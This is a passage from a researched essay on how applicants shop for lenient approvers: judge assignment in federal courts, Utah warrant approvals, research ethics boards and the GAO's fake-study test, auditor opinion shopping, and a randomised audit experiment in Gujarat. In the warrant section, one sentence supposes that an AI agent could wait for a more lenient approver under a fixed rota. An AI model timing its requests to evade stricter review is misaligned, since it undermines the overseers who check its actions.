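In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, the body of judges that sets policy for the federal courts, tried to stop plaintiffs from choosing their judge. According to U.S. Courts, the policy calls for judges to be assigned at random when a civil suit seeks a court order or declaration that would block or compel state or federal action. Courts can still send other cases to a division's only judge. The committee that proposed the policy accepted that trying a case at the nearest courthouse can be useful, but argued that this matters less when the ruling may affect a whole state or the nation.

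The policy therefore leaves out patent disputes between private companies. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024) reported that critics quickly objected to the policy's apparent focus on political cases. In its guidance, the Judicial Conference (2024) encouraged courts to review how they assigned all civil cases, but acknowledged that the law lets each district court decide how to assign them.

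The Northern District of Texas used that discretion to keep its system. Its chief judge told Senator Chuck Schumer, who had been pressing the court about the system since the previous year, of the judges' decision in late March 2024. James Ho, a federal appeals judge who opposes the policy, calls this kind of pressure "forum shaming" in the title of his article *Forum Shopping, Forum Shaming, and the Fear of Being Booed* (2025). Random assignment takes away only the plaintiff's power to choose a judge. It leaves judges as free to rule as before, so it is compatible with the protection they need from politicians who dislike their rulings.

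In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court made a favourable judge less valuable by restricting orders that protect people who are not parties to a case. Plaintiffs can still get broad relief in other ways, such as class actions. Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026) summarises a study of challenges to immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump. The study found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both chose favourable courts, but only conservatives chose individual judges. The limited evidence so far suggested that neither the 2024 policy nor *CASA* had curbed court shopping or judge shopping.

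The two sides may differ because of opportunity more than principle. The Brennan Center notes that most judges who sit alone in a division are conservative, so liberal plaintiffs have fewer chances to choose a judge they like.

By September 2026 the Northern District's chief judge was Reed O'Connor, who had publicly answered critics of judge shopping. KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026) reported on his influence over national policy. A Republican senator had introduced a bill to curb judge shopping, but court observers expected it to make little difference, according to Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*.

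The immigration study recommends assigning cases of national importance at random across the whole country, which would prevent plaintiffs from choosing the court or the judge. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* instead suggests giving both parties some say in who hears the case, on the grounds that reforms limited to certain courts or areas of law will not end judge shopping. For example, if each side could strike the same number of names from a list of judges, each would probably first remove those most favourable to the other. A judge hoping to attract cases would then have to be acceptable to defendants too.

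### Convenience, expertise and crowded courts

Divisions with one judge make sense for local disputes, because Texas districts are large and these cases are cheaper to hear near the parties and witnesses. But that is a weak argument for hearing a challenge to national policy in Amarillo if the plaintiffs chose Amarillo for its judge.

Expertise is a better argument in patent cases, which can be highly technical. But courts can assign these cases to experienced judges without letting plaintiffs choose the judge. In a federal pilot programme that began in 2011, participating courts first assigned patent cases at random among all their judges. A judge who had not volunteered for patent work could decline a case, and the court then reassigned it at random to one who had. This gives the parties a good chance of getting a specialist, though assignments would still be fairly predictable in a court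 with only one or two volunteers.

Concentrating cases can also affect people who never shopped for a judge. *Forum Crowding* cites research by Bert Huang on federal appeals courts that received a sudden influx of cases from government agencies. The busier judges became more likely to uphold lower courts' decisions in unrelated cases. If trial judges respond similarly to heavy workloads, a surge of patent suits could reduce the attention other litigants get.

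### How search warrants work

An American police officer who wants a search warrant submits a sworn statement to a judge or magistrate, who must decide whether there is probable cause. This roughly means that the facts would lead a reasonable person to expect the search to find evidence of a crime. The suspect usually doesn't know about the application, so cannot oppose it.

Judges interpret this standard very differently. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) cites a 1982 survey in which 166 judges said how certain they had to be to find probable cause. Their answers averaged about 45% but ranged from 10% to 90%. An officer could therefore gain a lot by choosing a judge who requires less certainty.

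A warrant needs only one judge's approval, and later courts rarely undo the effects of a mistaken approval. If officers relied on a defective warrant in good faith, prosecutors can generally still use what they found. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, defendants got physical evidence excluded in only 0.69%.

The classic study of how judges review warrants is the National Center for State Courts' *Search Warrant Process* (Van Duizend, Sutton and Carter, 1985). It used court files, interviews and direct observation in seven cities, which were not a representative sample. In the 84 proceedings the researchers observed, the median review took 2 minutes and 12 seconds. Such short reviews leave little time for careful checking, but they do not show whether officers had picked the judge.

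A later study of nearly 250 drug warrants issued in San Diego in 1998 found that a few judges had approved the vast majority. Officers may have sought those judges out, but the same pattern could arise if only a few judges were on duty to review warrants.

### Electronic warrants in Utah

De Figueiredo and colleagues studied a much larger set of warrants from Utah, where officers apply through an electronic system. Their data cover 33,465 submissions between March 2017 and January 2020, from more than 3,200 officers to 119 judges and magistrates. Officers can revise and resubmit an application after a refusal, which changes the results considerably:

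| Outcome | After the first submission | After any resubmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| Refused | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 3.9% | 1.2% |

Of the applications that were not withdrawn, judges approved just over 93% on the first attempt and 98% eventually. About 70% of the applications that failed at first were approved later. One officer submitted an application 17 times.

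The median review took about three minutes, and one approval in ten took less than a minute. Refusals took longer, with a median of nearly seven minutes, so judges seem to expect to approve an application, slowing down when they see a problem. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock search at night, based on a statement of almost 2,700 words.

The high approval rate doesn't prove that judges were too lenient, because officers have good reason to submit only applications they expect to succeed. De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and found several with little or no basis for probable cause. They still expected most approvals to be justified. The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study had inaccuracies and problems with its methods.

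### Waiting for a different judge

Utah officers can choose when to apply for a warrant, but they mostly cannot choose a judge by name. Each judicial district typically has one judge on call, with others as backup, for a shift of a week, two weeks or a month. Several officers told the researchers that they knew which judges to avoid and had often held back an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. Weekly shifts usually change at 8 a.m. on Monday, so an officer with an application ready on Sunday evening might need to wait only overnight.

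The researchers also found strong signs in their data that officers were shopping for judges around shift changes. They mentioned this only to explain why they could not compare applications submitted just before and after a change as if the timing were random, and they left a full analysis for later work.

Waiting for a more lenient judge could change the outcome, because some judges approved nearly every application while others in the same district approved fewer than 80%. Their standards may differ even more than their approval rates do. If officers save their weaker applications for lenient judges, those judges will refuse more applications than they otherwise would, and strict judges will refuse fewer.

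The 98% approval rate could reflect shopping, judges who would approve almost anything, or applications that mostly deserved approval, and the data cannot show how much each contributed. Resubmissions raised the approval rate by only about 7 percentage points, so officers could have gained at most about that much by going to another judge after a refusal. Officers may also have held back applications until a lenient judge was available. The data cannot limit the size of that effect, because those applications look like any other first submission.

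Even the resubmissions are hard to interpret. The courts did not keep refused applications, so nobody can check whether officers added evidence before trying again. The data also did not record who had refused an application, so the researchers inferred this from shift patterns and, in some cases, from who eventually approved it. The second method could hide cases where one judge refused an application and another approved it, which are the cases a study of shopping would look for.

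A better test would look for applications bunching just after a lenient judge takes over from a strict one. It would also need to separate urgent applications from those that could wait. Drink-driving warrants made up about a fifth of approvals, and officers cannot delay these for long because the suspect's blood alcohol is falling.

Urgent cases are also the best argument for letting officers use more than one judge. If the judge on call is asleep or busy, a backup can prevent the loss of evidence. Having a backup doesn't have to allow shopping if the system selects the judge. But if the rota is fixed, a police officer or an AI agent can still wait for a more lenient approver.

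Courts could also let judges see earlier refusals. Utah's system shows a judge whether anyone has already viewed an application, but it would be more useful to know that a colleague refused it and why. Federal wiretap law goes further by requiring applicants to disclose any earlier applications they know of that involved the same people or places, and what the judge decided. Under such a rule, an officer could still wait for a lenient judge but could not lawfully conceal an earlier refusal.

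## Ethics boards for research on people

In 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, considered a disclosure rule much like the one for wiretaps. Anyone asking an ethics board to approve an experiment on people would have had to reveal what other boards had decided about it. The FDA dropped the idea in 2006 for lack of evidence that researchers were shopping for boards. In 2009, congressional investigators revealed that one board had approved their fake study and two others had turned it down.

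### What the boards decide and who pays them

Most medical research on people in the United States needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) before it can start. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, explained the system in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). A board has at least five members from varied backgrounds, who consider whether a study minimizes the risks to participants, selects them fairly and tells them enough to decide whether to take part. The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it. It must review riskier studies again at least once a year.

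Most boards belong to a university or hospital, and their members are mostly staff who serve unpaid alongside their other jobs. Independent boards are separate from the organisations that conduct or sponsor the research. Most are businesses whose customers are mainly the drug and device companies that sponsor studies, so the applicant pays the reviewer, as in credit ratings.

University boards face pressure too, because research brings their institutions money and prestige. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) cites an academic medical centre that got about a quarter of its operating budget, nearly $200 million, from research. Members of an independent board are at least unlikely to judge their own colleagues.

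Researchers at a university usually have to use its board unless the university agrees to rely on an outside one. A company running a privately funded trial in doctors' offices has much more choice. If one independent board refused its study, it could hire another, and no federal rule required it to mention the refusal. The second board's approval would have the same legal force as the first board's.

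### The dispute over disclosure

The idea of a disclosure rule came from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. In June 1998 the inspector general published four reports on ethics boards, including one on independent boards. Some independent boards told the inspector general's office that there was a good case for making sponsors disclose earlier reviews, even though shopping could bring these boards customers.

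There was little evidence of how often sponsors switched boards. The HHS Office of Inspector General said in its summary report that it had heard of "a few situations" in which sponsors or researchers had moved to a new board that did not know about the first. Its staff had spoken to representatives of about 75 boards, but they had not audited any boards or investigated particular studies. They did not claim that participants were suffering widespread harm. They also used "IRB shopping" loosely, for sponsors seeking a quick review as well as those seeking a lenient one.

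The FDA took up the recommendation in March 2002. Its notice, *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), pointed out that the inspector general had never objected to seeking a second opinion. The concern was that the second board might not know about the first board's reservations. The FDA asked for comments on how common shopping was, and on several practical problems:

- Boards often ask for changes before approving a study, so the FDA would have to decide whether such a request counted as an unfavourable review.
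- A rule that covered only unfavourable reviews might imply that refusals were more reliable than approvals.
- A board might follow an earlier decision because it came from a prestigious institution, even if the decision was wrong.
- The FDA would struggle to catch sponsors who kept quiet, because it would not know about the earlier reviews either.

The third problem is serious because a second opinion adds little if the second board copies the first. But the second board could reach a provisional decision before reading what the first board said.

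Relias Media's *Under scrutiny* reported comments on both sides. Robert Nelson, who chaired the ethics boards at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, thought shopping might be widespread. His hospital had recently refused two studies, one of which was going ahead elsewhere, and he had no assurance that the other boards knew of his board's concerns. This may not have been shopping, since a sponsor running a trial at many hospitals would have approached several boards anyway, but the other boards could still have been unaware of the refusal.

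GlaxoSmithKline, a drug company, opposed a new rule unless there was substantive evidence that the existing safeguards were inadequate. The American Society of Gene Therapy worried that if a participant came to harm, lawyers might use another board's refusal in a lawsuit against the hospital that had allowed the study. Others argued that a board doing its job would find any problems by itself. But boards make mistakes, and in the worked example at the start, one known refusal more than halved the chance that an approved request was good.

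In *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), the FDA explained why it was giving up on a rule about shopping. It had received 55 comments, most of them from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and did not consider it a significant problem. Many worried about the work and delay of exchanging information, especially for studies at several sites. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research that HHS funds, also had no reason to believe that shopping happened regularly. The FDA concluded that shopping either did not happen or was not enough of a problem to justify a rule.

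These comments are weak evidence that shopping was rare. If a sponsor hides a refusal, the second board has no first-hand knowledge of it, and the first board may never learn where the study went. The sponsor knows, but has little reason to tell the FDA. The inspector general's anecdotes did not show that shopping was common either. Nobody had counted cases, and mandatory disclosure would have been one of the few ways to count them.

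### The fake surgical gel

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators tested the system themselves. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, described to a House subcommittee what they did:

1. They invented a medical device company with a mailbox for an address.
2. They used information from the internet to write a vague plan for testing a surgical gel, which was supposed to help women heal after an operation. It matched several of the FDA's own examples of devices that pose a significant risk.
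3. They forged a CV and a medical licence for the researcher in charge.
4. They looked online for independent boards, chose three whose initial paperwork was less burdensome than others', and sent them the study.

| Board | What it did | What its records or staff said about the study |
|---|---|---|
| Coast IRB, in Colorado | Approved it by 7 votes to 0 after minor edits | The device was "probably very safe" |
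| Second board | Asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the plan | It was "awful" and a "piece of junk" |
| Third board | Voted unanimously to reject it, according to a member | It was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |

Coast asked the investigators to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level but did not ask for proof of the animal tests. The investigators had falsely told Coast that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and Coast concluded that the device needed no further risk assessment. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have found no clearance. The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators, who had no medical expertise, withdrew the study from both.

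The FDA had already sent Coast a *Warning Letter* (2008) after inspecting it the previous summer. It sent a second warning in April 2009. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter*, Coast agreed not to review new studies of FDA-regulated products or let existing ones enrol more people. Later that month, Coast announced that it was closing. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reported that about 300 active trials had to move to other boards.

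Coast's chief executive, Dan Dueber, said that GAO had defrauded his company. Applied Clinical Trials reported that the investigators had forged the researcher's medical licence after Coast asked for proof of it, and had supplied a fake FDA clearance number. According to BioWorld, Dueber told the hearing that Coast had lost more than $100,000 and at least five jobs because of the affair.

He had a point about the forgeries, since none of the three boards questioned the licence or the CV. But the other two boards still saw that the study lacked evidence of safety. Kutz mentioned the false FDA clearance only in connection with Coast, so the boards may not have judged quite the same submission. This might partly explain why their decisions differed, but not why Coast failed to check the claim.

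The test showed that boards could disagree completely about a dangerous study, and that a sponsor could have gone ahead with the one approval it got. It did not show that real sponsors do this, because only the investigators were shopping for approval. It also cannot show how often independent boards approve bad studies. The investigators chose boards with light paperwork, which may also review studies less carefully. Even if they had chosen boards at random, one approval out of three would be compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. They tested no university boards, so the result is not evidence that independent boards are worse than university boards.

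GAO also set up a fake ethics board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. All six may have wanted speed rather than leniency. HHS registered the fake board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. An applicant who could not find a lenient board could therefore have created one. Since July 2009, boards that review research on FDA-regulated products have had to register, but OHRP now warns that registration does not mean it has evaluated a board's competence.

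### More reviews by fewer companies

GAO found that independent boards' share of reviews of research on investigational drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The 2021 figure may overstate the trend, because the pandemic disrupted research at universities and hospitals. The data also leave out some types of research and rely on voluntary submissions from researchers.

Private-equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, have paid for a series of mergers among independent boards. In 2021, two of the resulting companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the drug research that went to independent boards, or about 44% of all the drug research in the data.

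The people GAO interviewed disagreed about how private-equity ownership had affected the boards. Some praised their well-trained staff and ample resources. Others feared that owners who wanted growth would push for quick approvals to please clients. The boards' precautions include keeping people responsible for winning business off the panels that review studies and barring panel members from owning shares in the company. Mergers also leave a refused sponsor with fewer other boards to try, but the temptation to cater to sponsors remains, since either of the two large companies could lose a lot of business to the other.

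Inspections provide little information about leniency. From 2010 to 2021 the FDA completed an average of 133 a year, covering roughly 13% of the organisations that run boards, and OHRP completed about seven a year. The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards and 4% of its inspections overall. However, its letters to boards after inspections most often concerned inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, and a board can keep good records while approving studies it should reject.

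GAO still tracks how the agencies respond to its recommendations. In 2024 the FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. That share is low for the amount of research they review, though not for their number, since only about 2% of registered boards are independent. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

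There is still no accepted way to measure how well a board protects participants. HHS consulted experts in 2023 and 2024, and GAO marked its recommendation on the subject as implemented, although HHS had not adopted any new measure. One option is to give boards mock studies and see whether they notice the main ethical problems. This would be a larger and fairer version of the 2009 test. Giving the same studies to university and independent boards could also show which kind is more lenient.

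### One board for every site

A large trial may take place at dozens of hospitals, and traditionally each hospital's board reviewed it separately. This caused delays and could produce conflicting decisions about the same study. Since 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, has expected the multi-site studies it funds to use a single board. A similar rule for other research that the Department of Health and Human Services supports took effect in 2020.

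In *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the FDA proposed extending the requirement to the research it regulates. WCG, which could gain business from the change, lists four exceptions in the proposal, including one for highly specialised products that need local expertise. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (July 2026) still described the requirement as a potential rulemaking. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (August 2026) included a "Single IRB Rule" in a list of final actions and guidance documents, but that entry alone does not establish that the FDA had issued a final rule.

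To see what changes when one board decides for every hospital in a trial, suppose there are ten hospitals. As in the first section's example, a typical board approves 90% of good studies and 20% of bad ones, the most lenient board approves 30% of bad ones, and the boards err independently.

| Who reviews the study | Chance that a good study runs at all ten hospitals | Chance that a bad study runs at all ten | Average number of hospitals running a bad study |
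|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital's own board | 35% | almost zero | 2 |
| One typical board | 90% | 20% | 2 |
| The most lenient board | 90% | 30% | 3 |

Using a single typical board makes good studies much easier to carry out and does not increase the average number of hospitals running a bad one. But with ten separate reviews, at least one board would almost certainly refuse a bad study, which could alert other hospitals if they heard about it. With a single review, a mistaken approval exposes people at every site, so it matters far more if the sponsor picks the most lenient board. Hospitals that rely on an outside board also have no established way to judge how good it is.

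A single-board rule alone does not stop a sponsor from taking a refused study to another board before the trial starts. Disclosure of earlier reviews would therefore be more useful than it was in 2002. It would also be easier, because the new board would need information only from the few boards that had already considered the whole study. This would mostly remove the worry about exchanging information among dozens of local boards, which helped defeat the original proposal.

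### The case for more choice

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that researchers should be free to choose among accredited boards, because captive local boards are slow and inconsistent. There is good evidence that they are slow. In 1998 the HHS Office of Inspector General reported that independent boards took about 11 days to reach an initial decision, while boards at the academic medical centres it visited took about 37. GAO cites a 2019 study in which university boards took an average of 44 days to approve studies that needed review by a full panel. In GAO's own small sample, final approval took about 3 weeks at two independent boards and about 18 weeks at two institutional boards.

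Delays can keep useful treatments from patients, and a slow review is not necessarily a careful one. The academic boards in the 1998 inquiry typically met for about two and a half hours and handled an average of 18 new studies, 43 amendments and 21 reports of harm to participants, which left less than two minutes for each. Universities also spend some of the extra time improving a study's design rather than protecting the people in it. A researcher who could leave a slow board would avoid much of this delay, and the board would have a reason to speed up.

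Letting applicants choose their board is a less convincing answer to inconsistency, because it lets them escape correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. The boards that disagreed so sharply in 2009 were all independent and competing for customers.

Accreditation would not necessarily stop researchers from picking the most lenient board. The only active American accreditor of research protection programmes has accredited about 200 organisations, including all the major independent boards. It reviews their policies and interviews their staff but does not audit board meetings or decisions. Federal officials told GAO that there was no evidence that accreditation improved quality. Testing boards with mock studies would make it safer to let researchers choose their board, and so would the disclosure rule that the inspector general recommended in 1998.

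## Auditors chosen by the audited, and a randomised test in Gujarat

Companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Each year the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly, and investors and lenders rely on that opinion. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) cites a finding that more than 99% of American public companies receive an unqualified opinion, meaning the auditor accepts the accounts. As with search warrants, the high approval rate doesn't prove leniency, because a company can correct its accounts before the auditor signs. An unqualified opinion can also carry a warning, most often that the company may not survive.

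### Opinion shopping

Opinion shopping means replacing an auditor to avoid an unfavourable opinion. According to *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002), managers might do this because unfavourable opinions tend to accompany falling share prices, make it harder to raise money and may lead to executives losing their jobs or some of their pay.

Opinion shopping is hard to measure because a company gets only one audit opinion each year. If it changes auditor and gets a clean opinion, nobody sees what the old auditor would have said. Several American studies instead compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. The new opinions were generally no more favourable, so the researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

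Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that it is wrong to judge a switch of auditor by comparing the opinions before and after it. Suppose a company's finances have worsened, and this year its old auditor would be 80% likely to give an unfavourable opinion, while a new auditor would be 50% likely to. The company gains by switching. But the old auditor gave it a clean opinion last year, when it was healthier, so comparing the two years makes the switch look useless or even harmful.

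Lennox instead estimated the missing opinion from other companies:

1. He collected data on companies that kept their auditors as well as those that changed them.
2. He modelled how a company's chance of an unfavourable opinion depended on its previous opinion and its finances, such as its profits and debts. The model allowed new auditors to weigh these things differently from auditors whom companies had kept.
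3. For every company, he predicted the chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and the chance if it switched.
4. He tested whether companies were more likely to switch when switching lowered that chance, after adjusting for other reasons to change auditor.

In Britain, companies were more likely to switch auditors when they were predicted to benefit more from switching, and the link was highly statistically significant. When Lennox left out the companies that kept their auditors, as the American studies had done, the evidence of shopping disappeared.

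He then applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998, using 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which the company kept its auditor. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140, which is 0.7% of the audits in the sample. The estimate leaves out companies that got a better opinion by threatening to leave, as banks did with Moody's, because those companies kept their auditors.

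American companies already had to disclose a change of auditor promptly, along with any disagreements or unfavourable opinions in the previous two years. Britain had no equivalent requirement to notify the stock exchange. The American rule reveals past refusals, but a company can still dismiss an auditor before receiving an unfavourable opinion. Lennox found that the dismissals he linked to shopping came later in the reporting year than others. By then a company has a better idea of what its auditor will say, and a new auditor has less time to find problems. A later study, reported in the accountancy publication The Trusted Professional, also linked late dismissals to successful shopping, and it found more shopping where audit firms faced more competition.

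Company audit committees, which oversee the hiring and firing of auditors, are supposed to prevent this. In the American data, these committees were more likely to disapprove of dismissals that looked like shopping. Independent members were then more likely to leave committees that had disapproved, either because managers removed them or because they didn't want to be associated with the decision.

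The main weakness of Lennox's method is that the missing opinion is only a prediction. Managers and auditors know things about a company that aren't reflected in its financial ratios. Suppose some struggling companies change auditor after securing new funding that has not yet appeared in their accounts. They would deserve their clean opinions, but in the model those opinions would count as evidence that new auditors are lenient towards struggling companies. Since struggling companies also change auditors more often, this could be mistaken for shopping. The findings on timing and audit committees fit Lennox's explanation, but they depend on the same predictions. Even perfect predictions would not show whether the old auditor or the new one was right.

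Later studies using the method also differ on where shopping happens. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, found that Chinese companies influenced which partner within an audit firm handled their accounts, especially if the company was an important client. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found shopping between audit firms in Spain but none between partners.

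### Pollution audits for sale

An auditor's leniency is easier to measure when someone else can check the findings. For industrial pollution, a second team can do this by sampling the same chimney or wastewater pipe.

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered yearly outside audits of plants with high pollution potential. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

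The court had included some safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certification of auditors who filed false reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable, and the regulator hardly used them.

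Judging by their prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and some auditors charged less than half that. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants could shop for a favourable report, and a reputation for leniency could bring an auditor more business. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, so not every plant wanted the cheapest report.

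### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for audits by private firms. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
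2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a pool of research money, enough to cover the average cost of an audit and a small profit.
3. **Rechecks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of each auditor's readings again, typically about ten days later.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

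Rechecking a fifth of the work can catch most auditors who cheat repeatedly. If an auditor invents the readings on ten visits, and each visit has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten is rechecked.

But a single mismatch is weak evidence, because pollution varies from day to day. To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted each recheck from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation for that pollutant. They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. Random differences tend to cancel out in this score, so it can show whether an auditor habitually reports too little pollution.

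Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some plants in the old system. These checks did not affect auditors' pay, and the regulator never saw the results. They let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

### Fewer false reports

This table covers eight air and water pollutants, using percentages calculated from the researchers' regression estimates:

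| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when the colleges measured them | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, at most 66% of the readings that auditors reported as legal could actually have been legal, so a passing reading was weak evidence of compliance. The new system raised that upper limit to 92%.

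Many of the false reports put pollution just below the limit. For particulates, which are fine particles in smoke, auditors in the old system placed 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range, and 59% over the limit. Auditors had probably made up numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. If plants had really been just below the limit, because it is cheapest to clean up only as much as the law requires, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. The new system did not end this completely, as auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in that range, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

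Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The share of readings they reported as legal was 18 percentage points lower under the new system, slightly more than the 15-point gap for all auditors. If the old system's only problem had been that plants picked lenient auditors, each firm should have reported in much the same way under both. Much of the leniency therefore came from the arrangement auditors worked under, which is evidence of catering and not just shopping.

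The comparison has limits. The researchers gave priority to old-system plants whose auditors also worked in the new one, so the 29-point gap may not represent the old system exactly. Also, about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, despite the threat of closure. But submission rates were similar in the two groups, and adjusting for differences between plants that submitted audits and plants that didn't barely changed the effect on false reports.

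### Less pollution from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had submitted no audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research centre behind the study, puts the reduction at 28% and describes it as covering both air and water, but most of it was in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

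The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Accurate audits gave these plants the most reason to clean up, since the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it ordered disconnection or threatened closure in under 10% of cases. When they found pollution more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

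A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also affect the average. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimated reduction in pollution from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. The evidence that auditors reported more truthfully is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

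### Which parts mattered

The experiment compared the whole package of changes with the old system. It didn't test random assignment or central payment alone, and the researchers judged that they had too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show which part caused the improvement, although *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for audits of AI systems, credits paying auditors from a common pool.

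Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after adjusting for earlier trends. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers also showed auditors their first-year accuracy scores at the same time, so some of the rise may have come from that feedback.

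The rechecks may have had their own effect. At old-system plants, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently been rechecked. Higher income alone probably didn't improve reporting, since firms that earned more from the new system reported less truthfully under the old one.

Duflo and colleagues expected each part of the reform to depend on the others. Without rechecks, an assigned auditor could keep the fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business, and rechecks would have to outweigh that incentive. If the fee were too low, even an honest auditor could not afford to take all the samples.

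### Cost

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and produced about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They called these numbers far from definitive, partly because they left out the cost of running the equipment. Still, half the estimated benefits would exceed the estimated costs.

Inspecting more plants looks like a worse alternative. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment in Gujarat. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the regulator had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up.

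### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission to change a scheme the court had created. In 2015 Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state, along with a fixed fee that plants pay for each audit. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can influence the choice.

However, Gujarat did not adopt the rechecks. Academic experts were supposed to recheck auditors' measurements on site, but *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reported that officials were still only reviewing the written reports. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggested that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors might explain it.

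The state therefore adopted a combination that the experiment had not tested. Repeating the colleges' measurements at a random sample of plants would show whether assignment and fixed fees are enough without rechecks, but no one seems to have done this. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 review of air pollution in Gujarat by India's national auditor, the CAG, provides the closest evidence. It examined audit reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. The regulator was still assigning the auditors, but some readings in their reports did not match those from the regulator's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The regulator also did not publish the reports.

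These mismatches are a warning sign, though they don't show that false reporting had returned. Readings from different days can differ even if nobody falsified them, and CAG did not say whether the auditors' numbers were usually too low. Many of its other criticisms were about missing calculations of total emissions, which have little to do with leniency.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes, but neither had adopted one by 2019. Unlike Gujarat, they had no court order requiring outside audits and no established group of auditors.

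In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. One rule requires auditors to be assigned at random, but another includes in its list of auditors' tasks audits done "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the business under audit. Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported that businesses could hire auditors to check their own compliance. The rules ban auditors from having other financial ties to the businesses they audit, but leave audit fees to later guidelines. If those guidelines let a business choose and pay its auditor, they could recreate the conflict of interest the Gujarat experiment was designed to remove.

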